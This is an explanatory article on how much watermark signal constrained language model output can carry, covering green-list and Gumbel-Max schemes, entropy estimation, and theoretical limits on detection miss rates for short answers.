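# How much hidden signal a constrained language model output can carry

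## What a text watermark is and why predictable text resists it

A text watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a company places in its language model's output as the model writes. The signal consists only of word choices, with no invisible characters or attached label. Someone who holds a secret number, called the key, can test the text to estimate how likely it is that the model wrote it. Commercial AI detectors have no key and instead look for habits of style, such as frequent use of particular words.

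A text watermark hides its signal in the model's choice of words, so the signal is limited by how much choice the model has. A model writing a short story can continue almost every sentence in many acceptable ways, while a model finishing a sum has only one. Most requests fall between the two. An instruction may fix the length or layout, a supplied document fixes the facts, and a programming language fixes the syntax. Anyone watermarking such output needs to know how much signal the remaining choices can carry, and whether adding it makes the model worse at doing what the user asked.

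### How a model picks a word, and where a key comes in

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into the next-token distribution, which gives the probability that each token comes next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

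Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…" "Sugary" has almost no chance of coming next, but "overcast" and "grey" are both likely. A random number determines which one appears, and the choice hardly matters to the reader. A watermark replaces that random number with one that only looks random. The software computes it by feeding the key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs but whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

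A detector with the key recomputes the pseudorandom values (called side information) at each position in the text from the tokens just before it, then checks whether the words agree with those values more often than they would by chance. In the basic schemes, the detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. Anthropic compares the method to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of from dice. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can tell where they came from.

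The usual measure of how open a choice is comes from information theory. Entropy is the average unpredictability of a choice, in bits: for each option, multiply its probability p by log2(1/p), and add up the results. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit and four have 2 bits. If one option has a probability of 99% and a single alternative has the remaining 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. (A stricter relative, min-entropy, looks only at the likeliest outcome.)

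### The green-list rule

The best-known way of using a key is the green-list rule, which Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, credit to Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023). At every step the software does the following:

1. It hashes the preceding token together with the key, which means that it scrambles the two into an arbitrary-looking number.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list takes a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, for instance half.
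3. It adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the adjusted logits into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e^δ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. At δ = 2 the factor is about 7.4, so green tokens that held half of the probability before the bonus hold 88% afterwards. The lists change with the preceding token, so no word is green throughout a text and a reader sees no favoured vocabulary.

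The detector rebuilds the lists with the key and counts the green tokens. Text from a person, or from another model, should land on the green list at about the rate γ, because its author knew nothing of the lists. The z-score expresses how far the count G in a text of T tokens lies above that expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If the green list contains half the vocabulary and 60% of the tokens in a 200-token text are green, G is 120, compared with 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 2.8. For a 25-token text with the same proportion of green tokens, G is 15 against an expected 12.5, the standard deviation is 2.5, and z is only 1.0. About one unmarked text in five would reach 15 out of 25 by chance, but only about three in a thousand would reach 120 out of 200.

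The operator of a detector must choose how high a z-score has to be before a text is flagged as watermarked. Raising this threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, the share of unmarked texts wrongly flagged, but increases the miss rate, the share of marked texts not flagged. If the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the threshold is 117 green tokens in a 200-token text, or 19 in a 25-token text. If each token in a marked text independently has a 60% chance of being green, the detector misses about 30% of the 200-token texts and more than 90% of the 25-token ones.

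The 88% green share above applies only where the model had a wide-open choice. On a step where only one token is possible, the bonus changes nothing, and whether the token is green or red is chance, set by the key. A text with wide-open choices on about a quarter of its steps and forced tokens on the rest would therefore average a green share of 60%. The z-score grows in proportion to the share of free steps but only with the square root of the length, so if an instruction halves the share of free steps, the text has to be four times as long to give the same z.

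### Gumbel-Max sampling

The green-list rule raises the probability of some words above what the model assigned. Gumbel-Max sampling keeps the model's probabilities and changes only the source of the randomness. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to Scott Aaronson (2022).

At each step, the pseudorandom function uses the key and the last few tokens to assign each candidate token v a number r(v), with the numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of r(v)^(1/p(v)), where p(v) is the probability the model gave to v. Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the function assigns them 0.55 and 0.80. The value for "overcast" is 0.55^(1/0.6), about 0.37, and the value for "grey" is 0.80^(1/0.4), about 0.57, so the software picks "grey".

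The exponent 1/p makes the selection rule reproduce the model's own probabilities. Picking the token with the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. If r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at rate p. Among several independent events of this kind, the chance that a given one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here are the token probabilities, which sum to 1, so token v comes first with probability p(v). So across many keys, "overcast" still appears 60% of the time.

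To detect the watermark, the program recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up the scores −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text, r is an ordinary random number and each token adds 1 on average. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r, and their average score depends on their probability p. Where 1/p is a whole number n, the average score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. A token chosen from two equally likely ones therefore scores 1.5 on average, and one chosen from ten scores about 2.9. A hundred choices between two equally likely tokens would give a total near 150, which is five standard deviations above the average of 100 for unmarked text, where the standard deviation is 10. The watermark does not change the model's probabilities.

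Distortion is how far the distribution of watermarked output lies from the original one. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) allow any of several distance measures in *Distributional Information Embedding*. A convenient one is total variation distance, the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When the green-list bonus lifts the green share from 50% to 88%, this distance is 0.38. For Gumbel-Max, the distance is zero when the output distribution is averaged over keys. The literature calls such rules distortion-free, though the term has more than one sense. With one fixed key, Gumbel-Max is deterministic, so the same preceding text always leads to the same next token.

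Distortion also does not always damage the text. Nobody would mind a shift in probability from "overcast" to "grey", but even a much smaller shift from a right answer to a wrong one could do damage.

Both rules, as described so far, give a zero-bit watermark, which shows only that the text came from the model. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a user number, and the length of the message in bits is the payload. He et al. describe a decoder that returns either 0, for "unmarked", or the number of one of m possible messages. They define the information rate as log m divided by the number of tokens. To tell 1,024 customers apart, a provider would need 10 bits, which is 0.05 bits per token over 200 tokens. The miss rate must then also include cases where the detector finds the mark but reads the wrong message. False alarms also become harder to control, because each additional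 message is another pattern that unmarked text might match by chance.

### Why a token with probability near 1 carries almost nothing

Python programmers load a popular numerical library with the line "import numpy as np". After "import numpy as", a model's next token is almost certain to be "np", and Gu and colleagues put the entropy of that step at 0.048. Whether that figure is in bits or in nats (which use natural logarithms), it means "np" has at least 99% of the probability.

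Under the green-list rule, "np" is red for about half of all keys. Suppose it is red and has a probability of 99%, every alternative is green, and δ is 2. The bonus raises the combined probability of the alternatives from 1% to about 7%. The model therefore still writes "np" 93 times out of 100, and the detector counts a red token in a watermarked text. The other seven times, the model writes something no programmer expects there, and later lines that refer to "np" may fail. A bigger bonus makes these errors more common. At a δ of about 4.6, the green tokens would have half of the probability, and the model would get the line wrong half the time.

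If the key makes "np" green, the detector counts a green token, but it would count the same token in a human programmer's file. Gu and colleagues call this false inflation and point out that it raises the risk of flagging human work. Repetition makes this worse. If the hash depends only on the preceding token, "np" has the same colour every time it follows "as", but the z-score formula treats each occurrence as independent evidence.

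Gumbel-Max never forces a wrong token in this way, but it gets no more signal out of the step. Suppose "np" has a probability of 0.99 and gets a low random number, 0.10. Raised to the power 1/0.99, that number is still about 0.098. A rival token with a probability of 0.01 has its number raised to the hundredth power, so it beats "np" only if that number exceeds 0.977. The model therefore writes "np" almost regardless of the key, and the random numbers attached to "np" are distributed almost as they would be in unmarked text. Their average score is about 1.006, compared with 1 for unmarked text and 1.5 for an even two-way choice.

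No watermarking rule can avoid this limit without changing what the model writes. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a prompt leads to only one possible output. Any distortion-free scheme must then return that output, so marked and unmarked text are identical. A designer who accepts distortion can force a signal in, but the scheme will sometimes replace a token that the model was nearly sure of.

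This happens most obviously in code, but it also happens elsewhere. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", which has one correct continuation. It also mentions proofreading, where the user wrote nearly all the words and only a handful of corrections can carry the watermark. Which steps are forced depends on the context. After "2 + 2 =" the right token is "4" in a sum and "5" in a discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and neither case has an equally good alternative that could be selected using a key.

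### Present use and the law

Text watermarks are already in wide use. Yossef and colleagues note that Google has deployed SynthID-Text in Gemini. This method uses tournament sampling, a relative of Gumbel-Max. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks and warns that very short passages may contain too little text for a reliable signal.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text since 2 August 2026, and the extra time for older systems ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The voluntary Code asks for no watermark on text under 200 tokens (PPC Land, 2026), and European Commission guidelines (2026) place source code, including its comments, outside the marking duty. But how much signal a text can carry depends on its predictability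 as well as its length. A 300-token answer made up of names and dates may carry less signal than 100 tokens of fiction, though the Code expects a watermark only on the answer.

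## How to measure the freedom a task leaves

A provider can measure how much choice a prompt leaves from the next-token distributions that the model computes as it writes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Send the model the exact prompt, including any system instructions and retrieved documents, with the watermark off and the sampling settings that users get.
2. At every step, compute the entropy of the next-token distribution before drawing the token.
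3. Add up these entropies along the output, including the step at which the model stops.
4. Repeat this for several outputs and average the sums.

The average estimates the entropy of the whole answer, in bits. Dividing it by the average answer length in tokens gives bits per token. Averaging each answer's own rate instead can mislead. Suppose half of the answers have 10 tokens at 1 bit per token, and the other half have 100 tokens at 0.1 bits per token. Every answer then holds 10 bits and the average length is 55 tokens, which gives 0.18 bits per token, but the average of the two rates is 0.55.

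### Why the token entropies add up

Write an output as a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, …, with an end marker as the last one, and let h(y₍<t₎) be the entropy of the next-token distribution after the first t − 1 tokens. The model's probability for the whole output is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens:

P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

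log2(1/P(y)) = Σ log2(1/P(yₜ | y₍<t₎))

Now average both sides over all outputs. The left side becomes the entropy of the whole sequence, H(Y), by definition. On the right, hold the preceding tokens fixed and average over the next token, which turns each term into h(y₍<t₎). Averaging over the preceding tokens then gives the chain rule for entropy:

H(Y) = average over outputs of Σ h(y₍<t₎)

Outputs of different lengths cause no difficulty, because the model has no choices left to make after the end marker. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses this identity to measure how widely a model's outputs spread.

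Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes, certainly", "Yes, probably" or "No", each a third of the time, and count each word as one token. The first word is "Yes" with probability 2/3, so that step has an entropy of 0.918 bits. The word after "Yes" is an even choice between two, which adds 1 bit, while the model stops after "No". The token entropies therefore add up to 1.918 bits for each "Yes" answer and 0.918 bits for "No". The average over the three answers is 1.585 bits, which is log2(3), the entropy of three equally likely answers.

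### How many samples to take, and what one can tell

A simpler method records only log2(1/P(y)) for each sampled output. Its average is also H(Y), but it is usually noisier. At a step where the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is always 0.47 bits, while the simpler method records 0.15 bits 90% of the time and 3.3 bits 10% of the time.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for entropy and six other quantities on eight pairs of models. Averaging over the next token gave less noisy estimates in all 56 comparisons. The gain ranged from almost nothing to the equivalent of taking 17 times as many samples. For short stretches of text, *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) reports that two to four samples gave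 a stable estimate. Yang and colleagues took 50 samples per prompt.

Using token entropies can sometimes make the estimate noisier. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, stated that this could never happen when the same method estimates KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output distribution is from another's. Re and colleagues found a counterexample, and the method was noisier on 1.5% of their 4,096 prompts. The yes-or-no question above is a counterexample for entropy. Every answer has a probability of 1/3, so the simpler method always gives 1.585 bits, while the token entropies give 1.918 or 0.918 bits.

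A single output therefore gives an unbiased estimate, but the estimate can be poor because it shows only which steps left the model a choice along the path it took. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) say in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* that token entropies from one output tend to underestimate the entropy of the whole sequence. If the model samples its outputs at random, the chain rule implies that such estimates are correct on average, though the estimate from an individual output can be much too low.

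In a long output, log2(1/P(y)) per token comes close to the output's average token entropy, as Yang and colleagues show, so the method that takes less computation is enough. But that average can differ greatly from one long output to another. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a source that produces endless zeros half of the time and fair coin flips otherwise. Its average entropy is half a bit per token, yet a string of zeros cannot identify a user at any length. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses a request half of the time in a fixed sentence may seem to have enough entropy on average, but half of its outputs have no room for a watermark. The sum for each output is therefore worth keeping along with the average.

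The estimate predicts how well detectors work. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) took four unwatermarked responses to each of 5,233 prompts and added up the entropies of the first 100 tokens. Detection accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for the fifth of prompts with the least entropy than for the fifth with the most. The real gap is probably wider, because they prevented the model from stopping before 250 tokens, even when one line would have answered the question.

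### Shannon, collision and min-entropy

The entropy used so far is Shannon entropy. Watermarking theory also uses two measures that give more weight to the likeliest outcomes:

- Shannon entropy: Σ p log2(1/p)
- collision entropy, also called Rényi-2 entropy: log2(1/Σ p²)
- min-entropy: log2(1/p_max), where p_max is the probability of the likeliest outcome

Shannon entropy, collision entropy and min-entropy are equal when all possible outcomes are equally likely. Otherwise Shannon entropy is the largest and min-entropy the smallest. Suppose a model gives a standard answer half the time and divides the other half evenly among 1,024 alternatives. The Shannon entropy is 6 bits, the collision entropy is about 2 bits and the min-entropy is 1 bit.

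Shannon entropy is the right measure of how much information a long text can carry on average. Li and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 10% of the time, which has a Shannon entropy of 0.47 bits per flip and a collision entropy of 0.29. A distortion-free watermark needs roughly 32/0.47 = 68 flips to pick out one user among 2³² (about 4 billion), plus a few more to limit false accusations. An analysis based on collision entropy would require 112 flips, enough that no other user's key is likely to produce the same sequence by coincidence. The decoder needs fewer because it accepts a match only when the sequence was improbable enough.

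Collision entropy is based on Σ p², the probability that two independent draws agree. The signal in SynthID-Text depends on this probability. In one layer of its tournament, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model's distribution and uses the key to colour every token green or red with equal chance. A green candidate beats a red one, and the software settles ties at random. At least one candidate is green three times out of four if they are different tokens, but only half of the time if they are the same token, so the expected green share is 3/4 − (1/4)Σ p². Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *More Haste, Less Speed* to show that Shannon entropy sets only an upper limit on the signal. If the 1,025 answers above were tokens, the green share would be 69%, compared with 75% for 64 equally likely tokens, which also have 6 bits of Shannon entropy.

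Min-entropy is the right measure for a guarantee about a single short answer, where there are no other answers to average over. In the example, half of all users receive the standard answer however many alternatives exist, which limits how low the miss rate can go. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, measured min-entropy one token at a time. In routine tasks, the Llama and Mistral models they tested gave one token a probability of at least 1/2 at more than 90% of steps, so those steps had at most 1 bit of min-entropy.

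The sampling procedure estimates only Shannon entropy, because the other two measures do not add up along an output in the same way. The probability of any one output gives an upper limit on min-entropy. If the model writes a particular answer with probability 1/8, the min-entropy is at most 3 bits, and finding a likelier answer would lower that limit. For collision entropy, Σ p² equals the average probability of a sampled output. That average is easy to estimate for answers of a few words but not for long ones, where an output that is much likelier than the others, but still rarely sampled, can dominate it.

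### How much an instruction can remove

The valid set is the set of all outputs that follow the instruction, fit the format and agree with the supplied facts. As an idealisation, suppose that the model draws from the answers it would have given freely and keeps only the valid ones.

Let p be the share of free answers that are valid. Discarding the others divides the probability of every valid answer by p, so that the probabilities again sum to 1. If no free answer had a probability above p_max, no valid answer now has a probability above p_max/p. The new min-entropy is therefore at least

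log2(p/p_max) = log2(1/p_max) − log2(1/p)

If a share p of free answers satisfies an instruction, adding that instruction lowers min-entropy by at most log2(1/p) bits. If one answer in 1,000 satisfies it, the loss is at most about 10 bits, so an open-ended request with a min-entropy of 100 bits would keep at least 90.

The length of the text does not appear in this bound, but it often affects p. A request to mention Lisbon somewhere removes a fixed number of bits. A rule that applies at every token, such as a ban on the letter "e", removes more as the text grows. If each token of free text independently has a 90% chance of obeying a rule, the rule can remove up to 0.15 bits per token, or 30 bits over 200 tokens. Requiring facts from a supplied document can remove even more. A model that has not seen a company's accounts would almost never state the right revenue by chance, so p is tiny and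 the bound may guarantee nothing.

This bound does not hold for Shannon entropy. In the example with 1,024 alternatives, an instruction to give the standard answer has p = 1/2. It lowers min-entropy by 1 bit, as the bound allows, but it lowers Shannon entropy from 6 bits to 0. An instruction to avoid the standard answer also has p = 1/2, but it leaves 1,024 equally likely answers, so both entropies rise to 10 bits.

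Real models depart from the idealisation because an instruction changes the probabilities from the first token on, rather than filtering the model's free answers. The model may settle on one way of complying, which leaves less entropy than the bound suggests, or it may break the rule and write something outside the valid set. Yang and colleagues also found that extra detail in a prompt sometimes raised entropy, and they suspect that lists of banned words are hard for models to process. The bound gives a rough estimate before anyone has written the prompt, but sampling from the actual prompt is more reliable once it exists.

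### What sampling settings and training do to entropy

The model divides every logit by the temperature before turning logits into probabilities. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the tokens that were already likely. At a temperature of 0.5, a 90/10 choice becomes roughly 99/1, and its entropy falls from 0.47 bits to about 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the entropy is zero.

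Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, so a step can have at most log2(k) bits of entropy. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set level, often 90%. At that level, any token with a probability of 90% or more becomes certain. Both methods remove only the least likely tokens, so they never increase the entropy of a step. If the software applies them before the watermark, the watermark can use only the entropy that remains.

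A grammar mask blocks every token that would break a format such as JSON, then rescales the remaining probabilities. This can lower the entropy of a step, or raise it by blocking the most likely token. The mask differs from the ideal filter of the previous section because it checks one token at a time. Suppose 90% of unconstrained answers begin with "The" and continue in 1,000 equally likely ways, only one of which is valid. The other 10% begin with "A" and continue in 100 equally likely ways, all valid. About 10% of unconstrained answers are then valid, and the ideal filter would keep only those, leaving a min-entropy of 6.7 bits. A mask still lets the model begin with "The" 90% of the time, because a valid ending exists, but then blocks every other ending. That one answer therefore has a probability of 90%, and the min-entropy is 0.15 bits.

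Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant, greatly lowers the entropy per token. Yang and colleagues express this entropy as a branching factor, the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. Tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models, a loss of roughly 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of an answer, the factor sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2 (3.6 bits to 0.3).

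The training stage that reduces the branching factor most varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model, learning from example answers cut it by 42% and training on preferences between answers cut it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, example answers cut it by 15% and preferences by 26%. A provider therefore cannot use the entropy of the base model or of another assistant to estimate the entropy of its own assistant.

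### Measured entropies

The table converts published measurements to bits per token.

| Output | Model | Bits per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | GPT-2 | 5.5 | Li and colleagues |
| Free text | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.4 | Li and colleagues |
| Stories | Base model | 2.0 | Yang and colleagues |
| Stories | Same model after training on example answers | 1.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| Stories | Same model after further preference training | 1.1 | Yang and colleagues |
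| Science and maths questions, with reasoning | Six Llama-based models | 0.30–0.43 | Yang and colleagues |

At these rates, a 300-token story from the fully tuned model has about 330 bits of entropy, and 300 tokens of reasoning about a science question have 90 to 130 bits.

The rows are not strictly comparable. The models divide text into tokens differently, and Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 90%, which removes the least likely words. They also lowered the temperature to 0.6 for the science questions. Tuning made little difference at that setting, where Llama-3-70B had 0.39 bits per token before it and 0.36 after. Their averages also give short outputs as much weight as long ones.

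*WaterMod* (2025) found lower average entropy in short Python programs and school maths solutions than in continuations of web text. An average for code can hide large differences between steps, since the same program may contain forced tokens such as "np" and open choices such as the name of a new variable. Some schemes, including that of Gu and colleagues, therefore mark only the steps above an entropy threshold.

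Entropy also changes within an output. Yang and colleagues found that it usually falls as the text grows, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, entropy jumped and then fell again. Applying a rate measured on the first 100 tokens to a 1,000-token answer will therefore tend to overstate how much signal the answer can carry.

For models that reason before they answer, the measurement should count only the freedom left in the tokens the reader sees. If such a model picks one of four equally good titles during hidden reasoning, the title varies by 2 bits from run to run. But the model has already chosen the title before it writes the visible answer, so a watermark in that answer can't use those 2 bits.

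## The lowest miss rate possible on a short answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a one-line answer, and the model is equally likely to give any of ten suitable answers. If the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, a distortion-free watermark can catch at most 10% of the model's answers, whatever embedding rule and detector it uses. With 100 equally likely answers, it could in principle catch all of the model's answers.

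He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, proved the theorem behind both figures. It treats a whole answer as one choice from a list, so it applies to outputs of any length. The theorem uses four quantities:

- Q(x), the probability that the model gives answer x without a watermark
- α, the highest false-alarm rate the operator accepts
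- m, the number of possible messages, which is 1 for a zero-bit watermark
- d, the largest distortion the operator accepts

The lowest possible miss rate is then

min over P of Σ max(0, P(x) − α/m)

where the sum runs over all possible answers and P can be any distribution within distance d of Q. P describes the marked answers, averaged over keys. If the operator allows no distortion, P equals Q and there is nothing to minimise. An answer then adds to the miss rate only the part of its probability that exceeds α/m.

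### What the theorem assumes

The false-alarm limit must hold for every text that someone might write without the model, including the model's most likely answer. Without this strict condition, a detector could flag all ten of the model's answers if they were long sentences that nobody else would write, and it would rarely accuse a person. But it would be relying on a guess about what people write, which He, Liu and colleagues (2024) call unrealistic in *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking*. The strict condition makes sense for short answers, because a person and a model answering the same question will often use the same words.

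The theorem also assumes the detector has the exact side information the embedder used. A real detector has to rebuild it from the text and may get some of it wrong, so its miss rate can be higher than the theorem's.

The third assumption, secrecy, is that neither the text alone nor the side information alone reveals anything about the message. In their 2025 paper on multi-bit watermarks, He and colleagues explain that an embedder could otherwise send the message through the side information without using the text.

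Both error rates are averages over the side information, so an operator who keeps one key for years may see different rates. If the side information depends only on the key and the preceding tokens, it is the same every time a one-word reply is tested on its own. The detector will therefore flag either every "Yes" or none, even if its false-alarm rate averaged over all keys is 1%.

### Why no scheme can do better

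With a zero-bit watermark, the detector may flag a given answer x for at most a share α of the possible side-information values, because somebody might write x without the model. The probability that the marked model writes x and the detector flags it is at most P(x), the probability that the model writes x. It is also at most α, because the side information must take one of the values for which the detector flags x.

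Each answer therefore adds at most the smaller of P(x) and α to the catch rate. Summing these limits over all answers gives the highest possible catch rate, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

With m messages, the decoder can return only one message for each combination of answer and side information. The messages must therefore share the allowance α for each answer, an average of α/m per message. Secrecy makes P(x) the same for every message, so the rest of the argument holds with α/m in place of α. The proof doesn't depend on how the embedder works, so the limit applies to the green-list rule, Gumbel-Max, and methods that choose among whole answers.

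### Schemes that reach the limit

When all answers are equally likely, a simple scheme reaches the limit. It uses a cyclic rule that He and colleagues gave as an example in 2025:

1. Number the K answers and arrange them in a circle.
2. Use the key to pick a random starting point.
3. To send message j, give the answer that lies j places after the starting point.
4. To decode, count the places from the starting point to the answer received. If the count is between 1 and m, return it as the message. Otherwise, return "unmarked".

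The starting point is random, so the model still gives every answer equally often. With K possible answers and m messages, an answer from someone else lies within m places of the starting point with probability m/K. This is 1% for 100 answers and one message, and also for 25,600 answers and 256 messages.

The lowest miss rate is harder to work out when the answers aren't equally likely. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers, here called A, B and C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The false-alarm limit is 25%, and the side information is a random number between 0 and 1.

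| Random number | What the model answers | What the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | A | A |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | B | B |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | C | C |
| 2/3 to 1 | A three times out of four, otherwise B | Nothing |

The model still answers A half the time, a quarter from the first row and a quarter from the last. The detector flags A for only a quarter of the random numbers, as the limit requires. It misses everything in the last row, so the miss rate is 1/3. The formula gives the same result: (1/2 − 1/4) + (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/3.

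The last row holds the probability that exceeds the false-alarm limit. He et al. used such a redundant value in 2024, when they proved the theorem for zero-bit watermarks. A model's near-certain answers mostly fall into this row, where the detector ignores them. This makes them hard to detect, but it also protects people who write the same thing from false alarms.

In 2025 the same group extended the formula to several messages and proposed a scheme meant to reach the limit it gives. Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, showed that the limit is correct but the scheme does not reach it, because its decoder is too restrictive. They gave two distortion-free constructions that do reach it whenever there are no more messages than possible outputs.

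In the first of these constructions, each side-information value is a list of what the decoder should return for each possible output. With three outputs and two messages, one list might be "unmarked, message 1, message 2". The construction uses all six orderings of these entries, plus a seventh list in which every entry is "unmarked". For 100 outputs and two messages, it needs 9,901 lists. These constructions prove that the limit is exact, but they are far too large to run on ordinary text.

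### How many answers a watermark needs

If there are K equally likely answers and the operator allows no distortion, the lowest miss rate is

max(0, 1 − Kα/m)

The table applies this to three cases.

| Equally likely answers | Zero-bit, 1% false alarms | Zero-bit, 0.1% false alarms | 8-bit payload, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.996% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.96% |
| 100 | 0 | 90% | 99.6% |
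| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 61% |
| 25,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one answer is possible, the best zero-bit detector does no better than flagging 1% of texts at random. Each additional answer raises the catch rate by one percentage point, up to 100 answers.

The miss rate can reach zero without distortion only if no answer has a probability above α/m, which means the output's min-entropy must be at least log2(m/α) bits. This minimum is the payload's length in bits plus log2(1/α) bits for the false-alarm limit. The second term is 6.6 bits at a limit of 1% and 19.9 bits at one in a million. At 1%, an 8-bit payload therefore requires 14.6 bits of min-entropy, and telling 1,024 customers apart requires 16.6 bits.

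These amounts are small compared with the freedom in most long outputs. In the earlier example, an open-ended request kept 90 bits of min-entropy after an added instruction, which is enough for an 8-bit payload even at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The theorem restricts an operator mainly when the answer is very short or one answer is much more likely than the others.

A detector can also lower its miss rate by testing several short answers together. Two independent answers with ten equally likely options each form 100 equally likely pairs, so a detector that tests the pair could have a miss rate of zero at a 1% false alarm rate. A teacher could test the answers on a worksheet this way, but only if the same source wrote all of them.

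Shannon entropy is a poor guide to these limits. In the earlier example of a standard answer with 1,024 alternatives, the standard answer alone forces a miss rate of at least 49% at 1% false alarms. With 64 equally likely answers, which have the same Shannon entropy, the lowest miss rate is 36%. At the same false-alarm rate, no distortion-free watermark can catch more than 51% of outputs from the chatbot that refuses half the time in a fixed sentence, however long and varied its other replies are.

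An operator can estimate the limit for a real prompt by sampling. The sum in the formula equals the average, over answers y drawn from the model, of

max(0, 1 − α/(m × Q(y)))

Here Q(y) is the product of the token probabilities, including the probability of stopping. Suppose α is 1%, m is 1, and three sampled answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.001. Their terms are 0.98, 0.5 and 0, which average to 0.49. Three samples are too few for a reliable estimate, but every term lies between 0 and 1, so 400 samples give a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Estimating this average is much easier than estimating min-entropy itself.

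### What distortion buys

If the operator measures distortion by total variation distance, He and colleagues show that the minimum has a closed form. It depends on two sums:

- the excess E = Σ max(0, Q(x) − α/m), which is the miss rate without distortion
- the spare room S = Σ max(0, α/m − Q(x)), which is the probability that could be added to answers still below the threshold

The lowest miss rate is then

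max(0, E − min(d, S))

The embedder moves probability from answers above the threshold to answers below it. Each percentage point moved lowers the miss rate by one percentage point, until the embedder runs out of excess above the threshold, room below it, or permitted distortion.

The theorem doesn't distinguish between valid and invalid answers, but its formula shows how often a model would have to break an instruction to lower the miss rate. In the earlier example of ten equally likely valid answers and a 1% false-alarm rate, each answer has a probability of 10%, so all ten are above the threshold and have no spare room. Only invalid outputs have room. The model would therefore have to break the instruction 40% of the time to lower the miss rate from 90% to 50%, and 90% of the time to lower it to zero.

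Valid answers are no easier to catch than before. At a miss rate of 50%, the detector still catches valid answers amounting to 10% of all outputs. The additional catches, another 40% of all outputs, are all invalid answers that the user did not want.

The same trade-off holds for any set of K valid answers, whatever their original probabilities. If the share of invalid outputs is v, the valid answers have a total probability of 1 − v, and the detector can catch at most Kα/m of it. Therefore

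miss rate + v ≥ 1 − Kα/m

Allowing more false alarms lets the detector catch more of these answers while keeping every answer valid. With ten equally likely answers, raising the false-alarm limit from 1% to 5% lowers the miss rate from 90% to 50%. But the detector would then wrongly flag up to 5% of people who write one of those answers themselves.

If the valid answers are not equally likely, the embedder can first lower the miss rate by moving probability among them, which doesn't break the instruction. Suppose there are 20 valid answers, a favourite with a probability of 90.5% and 19 others with 0.5% each. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the miss rate without distortion is 89.5%. Raising each of the 19 others to 1% takes 9.5 percentage points from the favourite and lowers the miss rate to 80%, the same as for 20 equally likely answers. After that, each further percentage point of reduction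 in the miss rate requires making another percentage point of outputs invalid.

If a model had 100 valid answers and gave the first 50.5% of the time and the others 0.5% of the time each, the same method would cut the miss rate from 49.5% to zero. But the model would then give that first answer only 1% of the time. This would be harmless if the answers were equally good titles for a story. If the model had given the first answer most often because it was the clearest explanation, users would get worse answers that still followed the instruction.

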